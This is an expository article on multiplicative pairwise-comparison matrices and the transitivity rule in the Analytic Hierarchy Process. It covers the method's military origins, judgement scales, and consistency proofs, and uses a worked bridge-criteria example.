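# Multiplicative pairwise-comparison matrices and the transitivity requirement in setting priority weights

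## What a pairwise-comparison matrix is and what it is for

A pairwise-comparison matrix is a square table of ratios. The same objects label its rows and columns, and the entry in row i and column j records how many times more important an expert judges object i to be than object j. The objects may be criteria, such as the safety and the cost of a building project, or alternatives, such as the rival designs for it. Decision analysts use the table to work out priority weights, which are positive numbers, one for each object, chosen so that their ratios match the expert's judgments as closely as possible. The best-known method that uses such tables is the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s.

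The weights are easy to find when the comparisons satisfy multiplicative (or cardinal) transitivity. This means, for example, that if one object is twice as important as a second, and the second is three times as important as a third, then the first must be six times as important as the third. A matrix that meets this requirement for every three objects is called consistent. Experts rarely produce one, so much of the literature deals with how to measure the inconsistency and how to derive weights despite it.

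### Weights without an instrument

The Logistics Management Institute's *Identification of War Reserve Stock* (1972), a study for the US Department of Defense, was the first write-up of the method. In 1972 the American armed services held hundreds of thousands of items of equipment and spare parts in reserve for war, worth more than $13 billion, and they could not afford everything on their lists. The lists ran from weapons and gas masks to sunglasses and wrist watches, and under the rules every listed item was equally essential. In the study, an item's importance depends on the force that needs it and on the emergency, or contingency, that the force has to meet. No scale or gauge measures the importance of a contingency, so only experienced officers could judge it.

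An officer who has to state the probability of each of fifty possible conflicts will struggle. The Institute proposed asking the officer instead to compare two contingencies at a time and say whether they are equally likely or which is more likely. In some cases the officer may also be able to say that one is two or three times as likely as the other. The Institute thought it reasonable to assume that experts could make this comparison for every pair, but it recommended that the services test the method.

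In *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, written for the US Air Force, Gordon Crawford and Cindy Williams (1985) of the research institution RAND explained why planners might use a formal procedure instead of simply asking experts for a plan. The Air Force's long-range planners had to weigh such things as the importance of different regions of the world to American interests. Crawford and Williams argued that a formal procedure breaks an unmanageable problem into parts that an expert can consider one at a time. It also lets an analyst change one judgement and see how the result changes. They thought the greatest advantage, at least in government, might be that other people can repeat and check the analysis, which matters when the decision allocates a lot of public money.

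An expert could supply numbers without comparing pairs, by giving each object a score. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, the paper that founded the AHP, argued that comparing pairs provides useful redundancy. If an expert compares every pair, each object's weight rests on several answers instead of one, and the analyst can use contradictions among the answers to judge how far to rely on them. Saaty conceded that a good judge gets good results with any scale, including direct estimation. He thought less expert judges gain more from comparing pairs, because the comparisons show where their opinions are firm and where they are weak.

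### The entries, and how many questions they take

If the expert judges object i to be k times as important as object j, the entry in row i and column j is a_ij = k. The analyst then fills in a_ji without asking the expert, using the reciprocal rule a_ji = 1/a_ij. For example, if cost is three times as important as speed, speed is one third as important as cost. The diagonal entries are all 1, since every object is as important as itself. In the usual version, the expert's answers run from 1 to 9. The 1972 study also allowed a 0 for a pair that the expert could not compare, but the standard definition requires every entry to be positive.

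A table for n objects needs n(n − 1)/2 judgements, because each of the n diagonal cells is 1 and half of the remaining cells are reciprocals of the other half. Four objects need 6 judgements and ten need 45. The Institute's example of fifty contingencies needs 1,225, which is a lot to ask of a group of senior officers, though there are ways to ask for fewer. Fifty weights can then replace the 1,225 verbal judgements in every later calculation.

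The Institute explained the relation between weights and entries with pebbles. Suppose the judges have a precise balance. They find that one pebble weighs 305 grams and another 244, divide, and enter 1.25. With perfect measurements, every entry is the ratio of two weights:

a_ij = w_i / w_j

An expert who compares contingencies or criteria cannot measure their weights directly, so the expert estimates the ratios between them. The analyst then has to find weights w_1, ..., w_n that could have produced those ratios.

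Ratios do not determine the size of those weights. The pebbles give the entry 1.25 in grams or in ounces, and the weights 6, 3 and 1 give the same table as 60, 30 and 10. Measurement theorists call such a set of numbers a ratio scale, meaning that multiplying all of them by the same positive number loses no information. Analysts usually fix the scale by making the weights sum to 1, so 6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a constant, however, changes the ratios: adding 1 to each of 6, 3 and 1 reduces the ratio of the first weight to the second from 2 to 1.75.

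Priority weights form a ratio scale, so they carry more information than a ranking but less than a measurement in fixed units. While a ranking shows only that safety comes before cost, the weights can show that safety deserves twice as much as cost, so an analyst can use them to divide a budget or compute value per dollar. The Institute warned that its weights for the likelihood of contingencies mean something only in relation to each other and do not presuppose underlying physical probabilities. In its view, the calculation neither adds information to the experts' judgements nor removes any, so the weights can be no better than those judgements.

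### Two times three is six, and the expert says four

Crawford and Williams open their report with the smallest case in which pairwise comparisons can conflict. An expert compares three objects, A, B and C, and thinks that A has twice the merit of B and B three times the merit of C. If the expert also thinks that A has six times the merit of C, the three answers agree, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert instead thinks that A has only four times the merit of C, no set of three weights can reproduce all three answers.

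It is easy to see what is at stake by dropping one answer at a time. Two answers are enough to fix three weights, so each choice of two gives its own result:

| Answers kept | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 2 × B, B is 3 × C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A is 2 × B, A is 4 × C | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| B is 3 × C, A is 4 × C | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Object A's weight ranges from half of the total to three fifths of it, depending on which answer the analyst discards, and the analyst can't tell from the answers alone which one is wrong. Any method for deriving weights has to compromise between the three rows, and different methods can reach different compromises when there are more than three objects.

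In symbols, the transitivity rule is

a_ij × a_jk = a_ik for every three objects i, j and k.

The expert in the example breaks this rule but still has a sensible order of preference, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and A ahead of C. This weaker property, called ordinal transitivity, ignores how strong the preferences are. People can violate it too. Saaty's illustration was a sports tournament in which one team loses to a second, the second loses to a third, and the first beats the third.

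The word "consistent" describes only how the answers in a matrix relate to each other. An expert who is wrong about everything in a coherent way will still fill in a consistent matrix, and Saaty stressed that making a matrix more consistent does not bring its weights closer to the truth.

### From elections and psychology to the AHP

Comparing things two at a time is much older than the matrix. Around 1275, the philosopher Ramon Llull designed a voting procedure in which voters considered the candidates in pairs, and whoever won the most pairs won the election. The French mathematician Condorcet reinvented and improved it in the eighteenth century, according to the short history in *Towards quantification of incompleteness in the pairwise comparisons method* (2018). Both methods recorded which candidate won each pair, but neither put a number on the strength of a preference, as *A different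 perspective on a scale for pairwise comparisons* (2015) points out.

Psychologists have obtained numerical scales in two ways. In 1927 Louis Thurstone asked people only which of two stimuli was greater, and derived distances between the stimuli from their answers by assuming that judgements vary according to the normal distribution. Crawford and Williams give a typical use of this approach from market research, in which several tasters try new foods in pairs and say which they prefer each time, and a statistical model converts their choices into a scale. S. S. Stevens, who studied how people perceive such things as loudness, asked for ratios directly. In his technique of magnitude estimation, the experimenter gives one stimulus a value, say 10, and the subject assigns numbers to all the others in proportion.

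Stevens's subjects in effect fill in one line of the matrix and arithmetic supplies the rest, so the result is always consistent. Saaty objected that the experimenter has imposed this consistency and learns nothing from it. His own procedure, as Wedley (2017) describes in *Saaty 1977*, asks two questions about every pair: which object dominates, and by what factor. The first is Thurstone's question and the second is close to Stevens's. But Saaty wrote that the core ideas were improvised, that they grew out of applications, and that he had to fit them into the existing literature afterwards, so he did not set out to merge the two approaches.

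The first applications were military and diplomatic. Saaty spent part of the 1960s at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which conducted arms talks with the Soviet Union. His widow, Rozann Saaty (2017), recalled in *A Personal View of the Development of the AHP* that the negotiators had to decide how many Soviet weapons equalled how many American ones, and that he came away convinced that most decisions depend on intangibles that nobody knew how to quantify. He moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 1969 and worked as a consultant for the Logistics Management Institute. By her account, he wrote the mathematical appendix to the 1972 study of war reserves, which she calls the AHP's "birth document". It already contains the matrix of ratios, a way to calculate weights from it, and a way to combine weights from several matrices into one overall set.

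The 1977 paper set out the full theory for an audience of mathematical psychologists. In it, Saaty reported that the method had been used to design a national transport plan for Sudan, to analyse attitudes to growth among the planners of a large Mexican corporation, and to help an admiral improve the management of a US Navy unit. The name Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which came a few years later, refers to the way the method arranges a decision in levels, with the goal at the top, then the criteria, then the alternatives, and uses comparison matrices at each level. A textbook followed in 1980 and a program for personal computers, Expert Choice, in 1983. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, later gave Saaty its Impact Prize and named the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Navy and the Air Force among the users. That list came from a company that sells AHP software and had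 Saaty on its board of advisors.

RAND became interested in Saaty's procedure because the Air Force had taken it up for long-range planning. Williams and Crawford first examined it in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices* (1980), which they revised and expanded five years later. They accepted the matrix and the ratio questions but disputed Saaty's way of calculating weights from an inconsistent matrix. They proposed a simpler method, and the dispute is still going on.

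They also reported a deeper doubt from two other researchers, Veit and Callero, who believed that many problems may not be multiplicative at all. An expert may be sure that one region matters more than another but have no definite ratio in mind when asked whether it matters three times as much or five. The expert will probably still give a number if the form requires one. If that number does not stand for a ratio, there is no reason why two such numbers should multiply to give a third, and a broken transitivity rule would then be the fault of the question, not the expert.

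### Four criteria for a bridge

Suppose that a city has to choose between several designs for a bridge and wants weights for four criteria: safety, cost, speed of construction and appearance. An engineer answers the six questions. Safety is 2 times as important as cost, 4 times as important as speed of construction and 7 times as important as appearance. Cost is 3 times as important as speed and 2 times as important as appearance. Speed is 3 times as important as appearance. With the ones and the reciprocals filled in, the matrix is:

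| | Safety | Cost | Speed | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Cost** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Speed** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Appearance** | 1/7 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The numbers come from the eleventh example in Bozóki and Csató's March 2026 chapter, *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*. The bridge and its four criteria are an invented setting that does not appear in the chapter.

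Each row shows how important one criterion is relative to each of the others, so the 7 at the end of the first row records how strongly the engineer favours safety over appearance, and the 1/7 in the bottom left corner is the same judgement in reverse. The engineer ranks safety above everything else, cost above speed and appearance, and speed above appearance, so these judgements satisfy ordinal transitivity.

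The strengths fit less well. Safety, cost and speed repeat the case of A, B and C, with 2 × 3 = 6 against a direct answer of 4. The mismatch is larger for cost, speed and appearance. Cost is 3 times speed and speed is 3 times appearance, which makes cost 9 times appearance, but the engineer said 2. These answers put cost further ahead of speed than of appearance, although speed is more important than appearance. Any three objects, with the three comparisons among them, form a triad. Four criteria contain four triads, and in this matrix all four break the transitivity rule.

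## How an expert's judgement becomes a ratio

For each pair, Saaty asks which object dominates and how strongly. An expert can answer in numbers, such as the 2, 4 and 7 that the engineer gave in the bridge example, but many prefer to answer in words. If the engineer says that safety is "very strongly" more important than appearance, the analyst records this as a 7.

The reciprocal rule then supplies the 1/7 in the opposite cell. Wedley and Choo, in *A Unit Interpretation of Matrix Convergence*, treat each comparison as a small measurement in which the lesser object is the unit. If safety measures 7 with appearance as the unit, then appearance measures 1/7 with safety as the unit. This has to be true for lengths or weights, but it is an assumption for opinions, and Wedley and Choo remark that people's actual estimates in the two directions commonly fail to match. The usual procedure can't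 detect such mismatches because experts judge each pair in only one direction.

Saaty assumed that whoever compares the objects knows something about their relative value. Often a group does this, arguing about each entry until its members agree on a number. He reported that in more than 30 applications people were generally very content with the discussion and the outcome, though this is little evidence that the numbers were right. If the members answer separately, analysts usually take the geometric mean of their numbers, which keeps the entries reciprocal. For example, answers of 2 and 8 combine to 4, and their reciprocals 1/2 and 1/8 combine to 1/4.

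### Important over what range?

Asking which criterion is "more important" ignores how much the alternatives differ on each one. If the bridge designs all cost between 50 and 51 million, cost should hardly affect the choice, however much the city cares about money. If they cost between 50 and 200 million, it should matter a lot. Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, therefore argued that the expert should compare differences in value between actual alternatives. The analyst could ask the engineer whether it is better to move from the least safe design to the safest or from the most expensive to the cheapest, and how many times better. They acknowledged that nobody knew to what extent people already interpret the ordinary question this way.

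F. A. Lootsma proposed another way to word the question in *Scale Sensitivity and Rank Preservation in a Multiplicative Variant*. The expert imagines two designs, one better on safety by as much as the other is better on cost, and says which is preferable overall and how strongly. If the expert is indifferent, the two criteria have equal weight.

It is unclear whether the wording changes people's answers. In an internet experiment reported in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), 407 participants, mostly students, weighted their own criteria for choosing a job. Some saw the range of each criterion in the AHP questions and others did not, and the weights came out much the same. However, all of them had worked with the ranges in other parts of the experiment, so those who did not see them in the AHP questions may still have had them in mind.

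### Why the scale stops at 9

Saaty gave each odd number from 1 to 9 a verbal definition and kept the even numbers for compromises. The program Expert Choice later used slightly different words, which Huizingh and Vrolijk (1996), in *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reproduce:

| Entry | Saaty's definition | Words in Expert Choice |
|---|---|---|
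| 1 | Equal importance | Equally preferred |
| 3 | Weak importance of one over another | Moderately preferred |
| 5 | Essential or strong importance | Strongly preferred |
| 7 | Demonstrated importance | Very strongly preferred |
| 9 | Absolute importance | Extremely preferred |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Between the neighbouring definitions | "Equally to moderately", and so on |

Saaty used "demonstrated" to mean that the dominance shows in practice, and "absolute" to mean that the evidence for it is as strong as possible. He sometimes allowed an entry only slightly above 1 for two nearly equal objects.

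Saaty argued that the scale should capture every shade of feeling people can distinguish, but that the expert has to keep all the grades in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller had reported in 1956 that people get confused when they compare more than about seven things at a time, plus or minus two. Saaty took the upper figure, nine, as the number of grades and numbered them in steps of one from 1, for equality, to 9.

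Miller's finding concerns only how many grades there should be, not why they should stand for 1, 2, 3 and so on. Saaty stipulated the equal steps. His evidence for the numbers was a comparison with 25 other scales that people had suggested to him. He took verbal judgements from five applications, including estimates of distances, brightness and national wealth, and converted the same words into numbers with each scale. He then calculated the weights and measured how far they fell from the true values. On the whole the 1 to 9 scale came closest, although its matrices were not always the most consistent. Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2009), in *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative*, point out that such tests use things that can be measured, while people mostly use the AHP for things that cannot.

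Objects may differ by more than a factor of 9. Saaty compared the problem to measuring distances, where people use centimetres on paper, kilometres between towns and light years between stars. He solved it by sorting the objects into clusters of similar size and making the largest object of one cluster also the smallest of the next. The shared object connects the two clusters' weights.

### Five times five is nine

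Suppose an expert holds that A is 5 times as important as B, and B is 5 times as important as C. Transitivity requires A to be 25 times as important as C, but the highest answer on the form is 9, so the matrix is inconsistent even though the expert's opinions are consistent.

Replacing 25 with 9 also changes the weights. The expert's real opinions imply weights of about 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03 for A, B and C. After the replacement, the main methods of calculation, which agree when there are only three objects, give 0.74, 0.21 and 0.06. The weight of C almost doubles, and A falls from 25 times C to less than 13 times. This replacement alone brings the matrix to about the limit of inconsistency that AHP users normally accept.

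There are 81 ways to choose two answers from 1 to 9, and in 58 of them the product is greater than 9, so the scale has no value for the third answer that transitivity requires. In mathematical terms, the scale is not closed under multiplication. *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies* (Hayashi, 1999) lists this among the main objections to the AHP. The gaps between whole numbers cause smaller errors. If A is 3 times C and B is 2 times C, then A is 1.5 times B, but the expert has to choose between 1 and 2.

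Clustering allows ratios above 9, the top of Saaty's scale. The analyst can put A and B in one group and B and C in another. If the expert judges A to be 5 times as important as B, and B 5 times as important as C, the implied ratio of A to C is 25. But the expert never compares A with C directly, so the analyst loses the redundancy that Saaty valued.

The scale's ceiling accounts for only some of the inconsistency in practice. In the bridge matrix, it affects just one of the four triads. Safety is 4 times speed and speed is 3 times appearance, so transitivity requires safety to be 12 times appearance, which is more than the scale allows. For cost, speed and appearance, transitivity required a 9, which the scale allows, but the engineer said 2.

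### Other numbers for the same words

Many researchers have kept the nine verbal grades and changed the numbers. Cavallo and Ishizaka (2022), in *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons*, compared eight of the resulting scales. In the table, x is the grade, from 1 for "equal" to 9 for "absolute", and the formula gives the number that goes into the matrix.

| Scale | Entry for grade x | x = 3 (weak) | x = 5 (strong) | x = 7 (very strong) | x = 9 (absolute) |
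|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Saaty) | x | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Power | x² | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 |
| Geometric | 2^(x − 1) | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Logarithmic | log₂(x + 1) | 2 | 2.58 | 3 | 3.32 |
| Root | √x | 1.73 | 2.24 | 2.65 | 3 |
| Inverse linear | 9/(10 − x) | 1.29 | 1.8 | 3 | 9 |
| Balanced | (9 + x)/(11 − x) | 1.5 | 2.33 | 4 | 9 |
| Balanced power | 9^((x − 1)/8) | 1.73 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |

Lootsma was the main advocate of the geometric scale. He found that people divide price ranges, and quantities in many unrelated fields, into about four broad categories, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Adding a halfway grade between categories makes every step multiply the ratio by 2. His general formula is r = e^(γδ), where δ counts the steps away from indifference and γ sets the size of a step. A factor of 2 corresponds to a γ of about 0.7. He advised analysts to repeat the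 calculation with γ at 0.5 and at 1, and proved that changing γ this way never changes the order of the weights if they come from a regression on logarithms.

The geometric scale suits the transitivity rule because multiplying ratios amounts to adding steps. If B is two steps above C and A is two steps above B, then A is four steps above C, and the ratio 4 × 4 = 16 is on the scale. The scale still has a maximum, but the expert reaches it only after eight steps. Lootsma thought the large ratios fitted comparisons of alternatives. For criteria he used a scale with smaller ratios, on which "somewhat more important" means 2 and no ratio exceeds 16. His version of the AHP has never become as popular as the original, according to *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*, a later study of the scaling problem.

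Salo and Hämäläinen were concerned about the weights that the ratios produce. With two objects, an entry of a gives the preferred object a weight of a/(a + 1). On Saaty's scale, moving from 1 to 2 raises that weight from 50 to 67 per cent, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it by only about one percentage point. The scale is therefore crude for objects that are nearly equal, where experts might want to make fine distinctions. The balanced scale uses the ratios that produce evenly spaced weights of 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 90 per cent. The inverse linear scale, which Ma and Zheng proposed in 1991, has a similar effect because it spaces the reciprocals of the ratios evenly, at 1, 8/9, 7/9 and so on down to 1/9.

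Dodd, Donegan and McMaster designed their scale to address the upper limit. In the version Hayashi describes, "strong" stands for 1.72, grade 8 for 3.73 and grade 9 for 13.93. Since 3.73 × 3.73 is about 13.9, an expert who gives grade 8 twice can express the combined ratio as grade 9, and only combinations that include a grade 9 exceed the scale. Fülöp and colleagues argued in 2010 that a scale from 1 to 3 has better mathematical foundations than longer ones, according to *Pairwise comparison matrix in multiple criteria decision making* (Kou, Ergu and colleagues, 2016). But if an expert means the numbers literally, two answers of 2 combine to give 4, which exceeds that scale.

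An engineer comparing only two criteria says that safety is strongly more important than cost. On Saaty's scale the entry for this judgement is 5, which gives safety 83 per cent of the weight and cost 17. On the balanced scale the entry is 2.33, and the split is 70 to 30. If the weights divide a budget, cost receives nearly twice as much money under the balanced scale as under Saaty's, from the same judgement. Under the geometric scale, cost would receive 6 per cent.

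The difference grows with more criteria. If one of seven criteria is strongly more important than each of the others, which are all equal, its weight is 45 per cent on Saaty's scale and 28 per cent on the balanced one. These figures come from *Judgment Scales of the Analytical Hierarchy Process* (2018), which argues that the balanced scale spaces weights evenly only for two objects. It proposes changing the matrix entry to (9 + (n − 1)x)/(9 + n − x), where n is the number of objects and x is the judgement on Saaty's scale. This gives a weight of 37 per cent in this case.

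The choice of scale can change which candidate ranks first for a job. Ishizaka and colleagues imagined a firm choosing a sales engineer from a brilliant engineer who sells badly, a brilliant seller who is a poor engineer, and an all-rounder. They tested every set of judgements that fitted this description and stayed within the usual inconsistency limit. When they combined the scores by a weighted sum, as the AHP normally does, the all-rounder never won with the geometric or power scale. The all-rounder won most often with the logarithmic scale and multiplication instead of addition. They counted this as a merit because standard economic theory assumes that people prefer a mixture to an extreme, but that assumption might not suit a firm that needs one outstanding engineer.

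### What people mean by "strong"

Huizingh and Vrolijk tested whether it matters if people answer in words or numbers. They asked 180 students at Groningen to compare features of rooms to rent, such as rent, size and location. Half answered with numbers from 1 to 9, and the other half with phrases that the researchers converted to numbers using the Expert Choice table. The students also rated 25 rooms and divided 100 points among four others, so the researchers could check which group's weights better predicted their preferences. In both groups, the weights picked the student's favourite among the 25 rooms about half the time. Among the four rooms, the weights succeeded in 53 per cent of cases for students who answered in numbers and 47 per cent for those who answered in words, a difference that could easily be chance.

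The phrases did, however, exaggerate the differences between features. For all five criteria, the gap between the weights of the best and worst features was significantly wider in the group that used phrases. For location, the gap was 0.59 with phrases and 0.50 with numbers. Huizingh and Vrolijk concluded that most people take "moderately preferred" to mean less than 3, and that phrases may still be worth a small loss of accuracy because they are easier to use.

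People also mean different things by the same phrase. Huizingh and Vrolijk recount research on probability in which interpretations of "very likely" ranged from 30 to 99 per cent. Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, asked people to show what the AHP phrases meant by adjusting the heights of bars on a screen. The meanings varied with the person and with the set of objects being compared, so even a conversion table made for one person might not apply to their next decision.

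In an internet experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave some participants Saaty's scale and others the balanced one. If people think in ratios, they should choose stronger words when each word stands for a smaller number. Answers above "strong" made up 45 per cent of the total on the balanced scale and 30 per cent on Saaty's, so people did adjust somewhat, although the two researchers reported that both groups used each phrase about equally often and suspected that people pay no attention to the numbers. The adjustment was too small to make the ratios agree. The average ratio between the two most important criteria was 3.8 or 3.9 on Saaty's scale and only 2.2 or 2.4 on the balanced one. When the same people weighted the criteria by four other methods, the average ratios were all between 1.2 and 1.9.

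The balanced scale also produced more consistent answers, but part of that gain comes from the scale itself. Hayashi filled matrices at random and found that they too look more consistent on the balanced scale.

A more serious worry is that the ratio may come from the form rather than from the expert. In *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, people judged how many times more prestigious a physician is than a trash collector. The median answer was 4 when the largest ratio in the instructions was 4, and 64 when it was 64. This fits the psychologist Michael Birnbaum's theory that people asked for a ratio actually judge a difference, and it supports the doubt that Veit and Callero raised about the AHP. Results are better when the objects have real ratios. In *A comparative study on precision of pairwise comparison matrices* (Cavallo, Mazurek and Ramik, 2023), people compared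 the areas of four geometric figures, and those who gave ratios were more precise than those who used either of two other kinds of scale. It's far from obvious that prestige, or the importance of safety, has real ratios as area does.

Cavallo and Ishizaka tested which numbers best match the words. They showed 66 architecture students in Naples the distances from Naples to three sets of cities, in the surrounding region, in Italy and in Europe, and asked them to say, in words like Saaty's, how much farther one city was than another. After discarding 14 students who got the order of the cities wrong, they converted the words with all eight scales and compared the results with the true ratios. The inverse linear scale fitted best for 28 of the 52 remaining students in the first two sets and for 37 in the third. Saaty's scale was not the best for anyone. Its entries were typically wrong by a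 factor of 2.1 to 2.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for the inverse linear scale.

The tests used different distances, which may be why this looks like the opposite of Saaty's result. None of the regional cities was much more than twice as far away as another, and even in the European set six of the ten true ratios were below 2. Such small ratios favour scales that give small numbers to moderate words. In Saaty's test of distances from Philadelphia, the farthest city, Tokyo, was almost 19 times as far away as the nearest, Montreal. The best conversion seems to depend on how spread out the objects are, which nobody knows beforehand for criteria like safety and appearance. Cavallo and Ishizaka accept that a scale made for the problem may do better when the analyst has some idea of the spread.

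Vrolijk and Huizingh (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Scale Sensitivity in the AHP*, tested scales on preferences instead of measurements. They used four scales to convert 89 people's verbal comparisons of apartments into numbers, and found that the scales differed significantly in how well they predicted which apartments people liked. Some analysts therefore calibrate a scale for each expert. The expert describes the relative areas of drawn figures in words, and the analyst uses the actual areas to assign a number to each word. Cavallo and Ishizaka caution that the result may depend on the figures chosen. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend a simpler approach, which is to apply several scales to the same answers and see whether the decision changes.

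## The rule that ratios must multiply through intermediate objects

The transitivity rule follows from what the entries of the matrix stand for. If every entry is a ratio of two weights, a_ij = w_i/w_j, then multiplying two entries that share an object gives

a_ij × a_jk = (w_i / w_j) × (w_j / w_k) = w_i / w_k = a_ik

The weight of the intermediate object j appears once in the denominator and once in the numerator, so it cancels. Suppose we add a third pebble of 122 grams to the two of 305 and 244 grams. The 305-gram pebble is 1.25 times as heavy as the 244-gram pebble, which is twice as heavy as the 122-gram pebble, and 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 is the ratio of 305 to 122. The result is the same with any other pebble as the intermediate object.

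This proves that a table made from weights obeys the rule. Conversely, any table that obeys the rule can be made from some set of weights.

### Five descriptions of a consistent matrix

For a matrix with positive, reciprocal entries, the following statements are equivalent, so if one is true they all are:

- Every triad obeys the rule a_ij × a_jk = a_ik.
- Some set of weights reproduces every entry as a ratio.
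- Every row is a multiple of the first row.
- The entries round any closed cycle of objects multiply to 1.
- The principal eigenvalue of the matrix, λmax, equals the number of objects, n.

Pant, Kumar and Mazurek (2024), in *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties*, give a similar list, which they take from Saaty. The statement about cycles comes from Furtado and Johnson (2025), in *Completions of pairwise comparison data that minimize the triad measure of inconsistency*.

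When the answers satisfy the transitivity rule, we can give each object the weight w_i = a_i1, which is how many times more important it is than the first object. Then w_i/w_j = a_i1/a_j1, which equals a_i1 × a_1j by the reciprocal rule and a_ij by the transitivity rule. Any other column would also work, as Williams and Crawford noted. For the consistent answers 2, 3 and 6, all three columns give the same weights. If the expert says 4 instead of 6, the columns give the three different sets of weights that came from dropping one answer at a time.

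Ramík and Vlach, in *Measuring Consistency and Inconsistency of Pair Comparison Systems*, prove the same result without relying on a single column. They set each object's weight to the geometric mean of its row. The ratio of the weights of objects i and j is then the nth root of the product of n factors, a_ik × a_kj, one for each intermediate object k. Under the rule, every factor equals a_ij, so the ratio does too.

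If weights exist, row i contains w_i/w_1, w_i/w_2 and so on, which is the first row multiplied by w_i/w_1. Conversely, suppose row i is c_i times the first row, so that a_ik = c_i × a_1k for every k. The diagonal entry a_ii is 1, so c_i = 1/a_1i = a_i1. Every entry is then a_ik = a_i1 × a_1k = a_i1/a_k1, so the first column again gives the weights. Such a matrix has rank one. In the bridge matrix, dividing the safety row by the cost row gives 2, 2, 1.33 and 3.5, which would all be equal if the matrix were consistent.

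**Cycles.** A cycle starts at one object, passes through others and returns to the first. If the entries are ratios of weights, the product of the entries around the cycle is 1, because each weight appears once on top and once on the bottom. Similarly, if exchange rates are consistent, a traveller who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars ends up with the original sum, apart from fees. The transitivity rule is the case of a cycle through three objects, since a_ij × a_jk × a_ki = 1 is equivalent to a_ij × a_jk = a_ik.

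Multiplying a matrix by a list of weights means multiplying each entry in a row by the weight for its column, then adding the products to get one number per row. When the entries are w_i/w_j, each of the n products in row i is (w_i/w_j) × w_j = w_i, so the row gives n × w_i. Every weight therefore becomes n times as large. For other matrices the factor may not be n. An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which some list w, not all zeros, satisfies Aw = λw. Perron's theorem guarantees that every matrix with positive entries has a largest eigenvalue, λmax, with a list w whose numbers are all positive.

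Saaty proved that λmax is never less than n, and that it equals n only if the matrix is consistent. The proof needs nothing beyond school algebra:

1. Row i of Aw = λmax w says that the sum of a_ij × w_j over all j equals λmax × w_i. Dividing by w_i gives a sum of terms a_ij × w_j/w_i that equals λmax.
2. Adding up all n rows gives n × λmax.
3. The n diagonal terms are each 1. The others come in pairs. If y stands for a_ij × w_j/w_i, the term for the opposite cell is a_ji × w_i/w_j, which is 1/y.
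4. For any positive y, y + 1/y is at least 2. This is because (y − 1)² cannot be negative, so y² + 1 is at least 2y, and dividing by y gives the result. The sum is exactly 2 only when y = 1.
5. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is at least n + n(n − 1) = n², which makes λmax at least n.
6. If λmax equals n, every pair must add up to exactly 2, so every y is 1 and every a_ij equals w_i/w_j.

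For the bridge matrix λmax is about 4.20, when four consistent criteria would give 4. Saaty built his measure of inconsistency on this excess.

The rule also applies to experts who divide points between two objects instead of stating a ratio. In Ramík and Vlach's example, the expert splits 100 points 60 to 40 between a first object and a second, and 70 to 30 between the second and a third. The ratios are 1.5 and 2.33, which multiply to 3.5, so the split between the first and the third should be about 78 to 22. The rule also applies to the share of people who prefer one product to another. If those shares satisfy it, each product has a positive value f, unique up to a common multiplier, and the share who prefer x to y is f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)).

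### Three answers settle the other three

Any column of a consistent matrix gives the weights, so an expert who obeyed the rule would only have to answer n − 1 questions. If the engineer had only compared safety with each of the other criteria, the analyst could have worked out the remaining three entries. A chain of comparisons also works. Koczkodaj, Smarzewski and Szybowski (2020), in *On orthogonal projections on the space of consistent pairwise comparisons matrices*, generate the whole matrix from the n − 1 entries just above the diagonal, which compare the first object with the second, the second with the third, and so on.

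In the bridge matrix these entries are 2, 3 and 3. They imply that safety has 6 times the weight of speed and 18 times the weight of appearance, and that cost has 9 times the weight of appearance. The engineer answered 4, 7 and 2 for those pairs. These three extra answers serve as checks, and all of them conflict with the implied ratios. With fifty contingencies, 49 answers would determine the weights and the other 1,176 would be checks.

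The n − 1 answers have to form a spanning tree, meaning that they link all the objects without closing a cycle. If the engineer compares only safety, cost and speed with each other, the three answers leave appearance unconnected, and its weight could be anything. *New inconsistency indicators for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices* (2019) reports that an expert has to supply at least one spanning tree for all the objects to be comparable.

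There are 20 ways to choose three of the engineer's six answers. Four of them form a closed triangle, which leaves 16 spanning trees. Each gives a complete set of weights:

| Answers kept | Safety | Cost | Speed | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against each of the others | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Safety–cost, cost–speed, speed–appearance | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Safety–speed, speed–appearance, cost–appearance | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
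| Safety–appearance, speed–appearance, cost–speed | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

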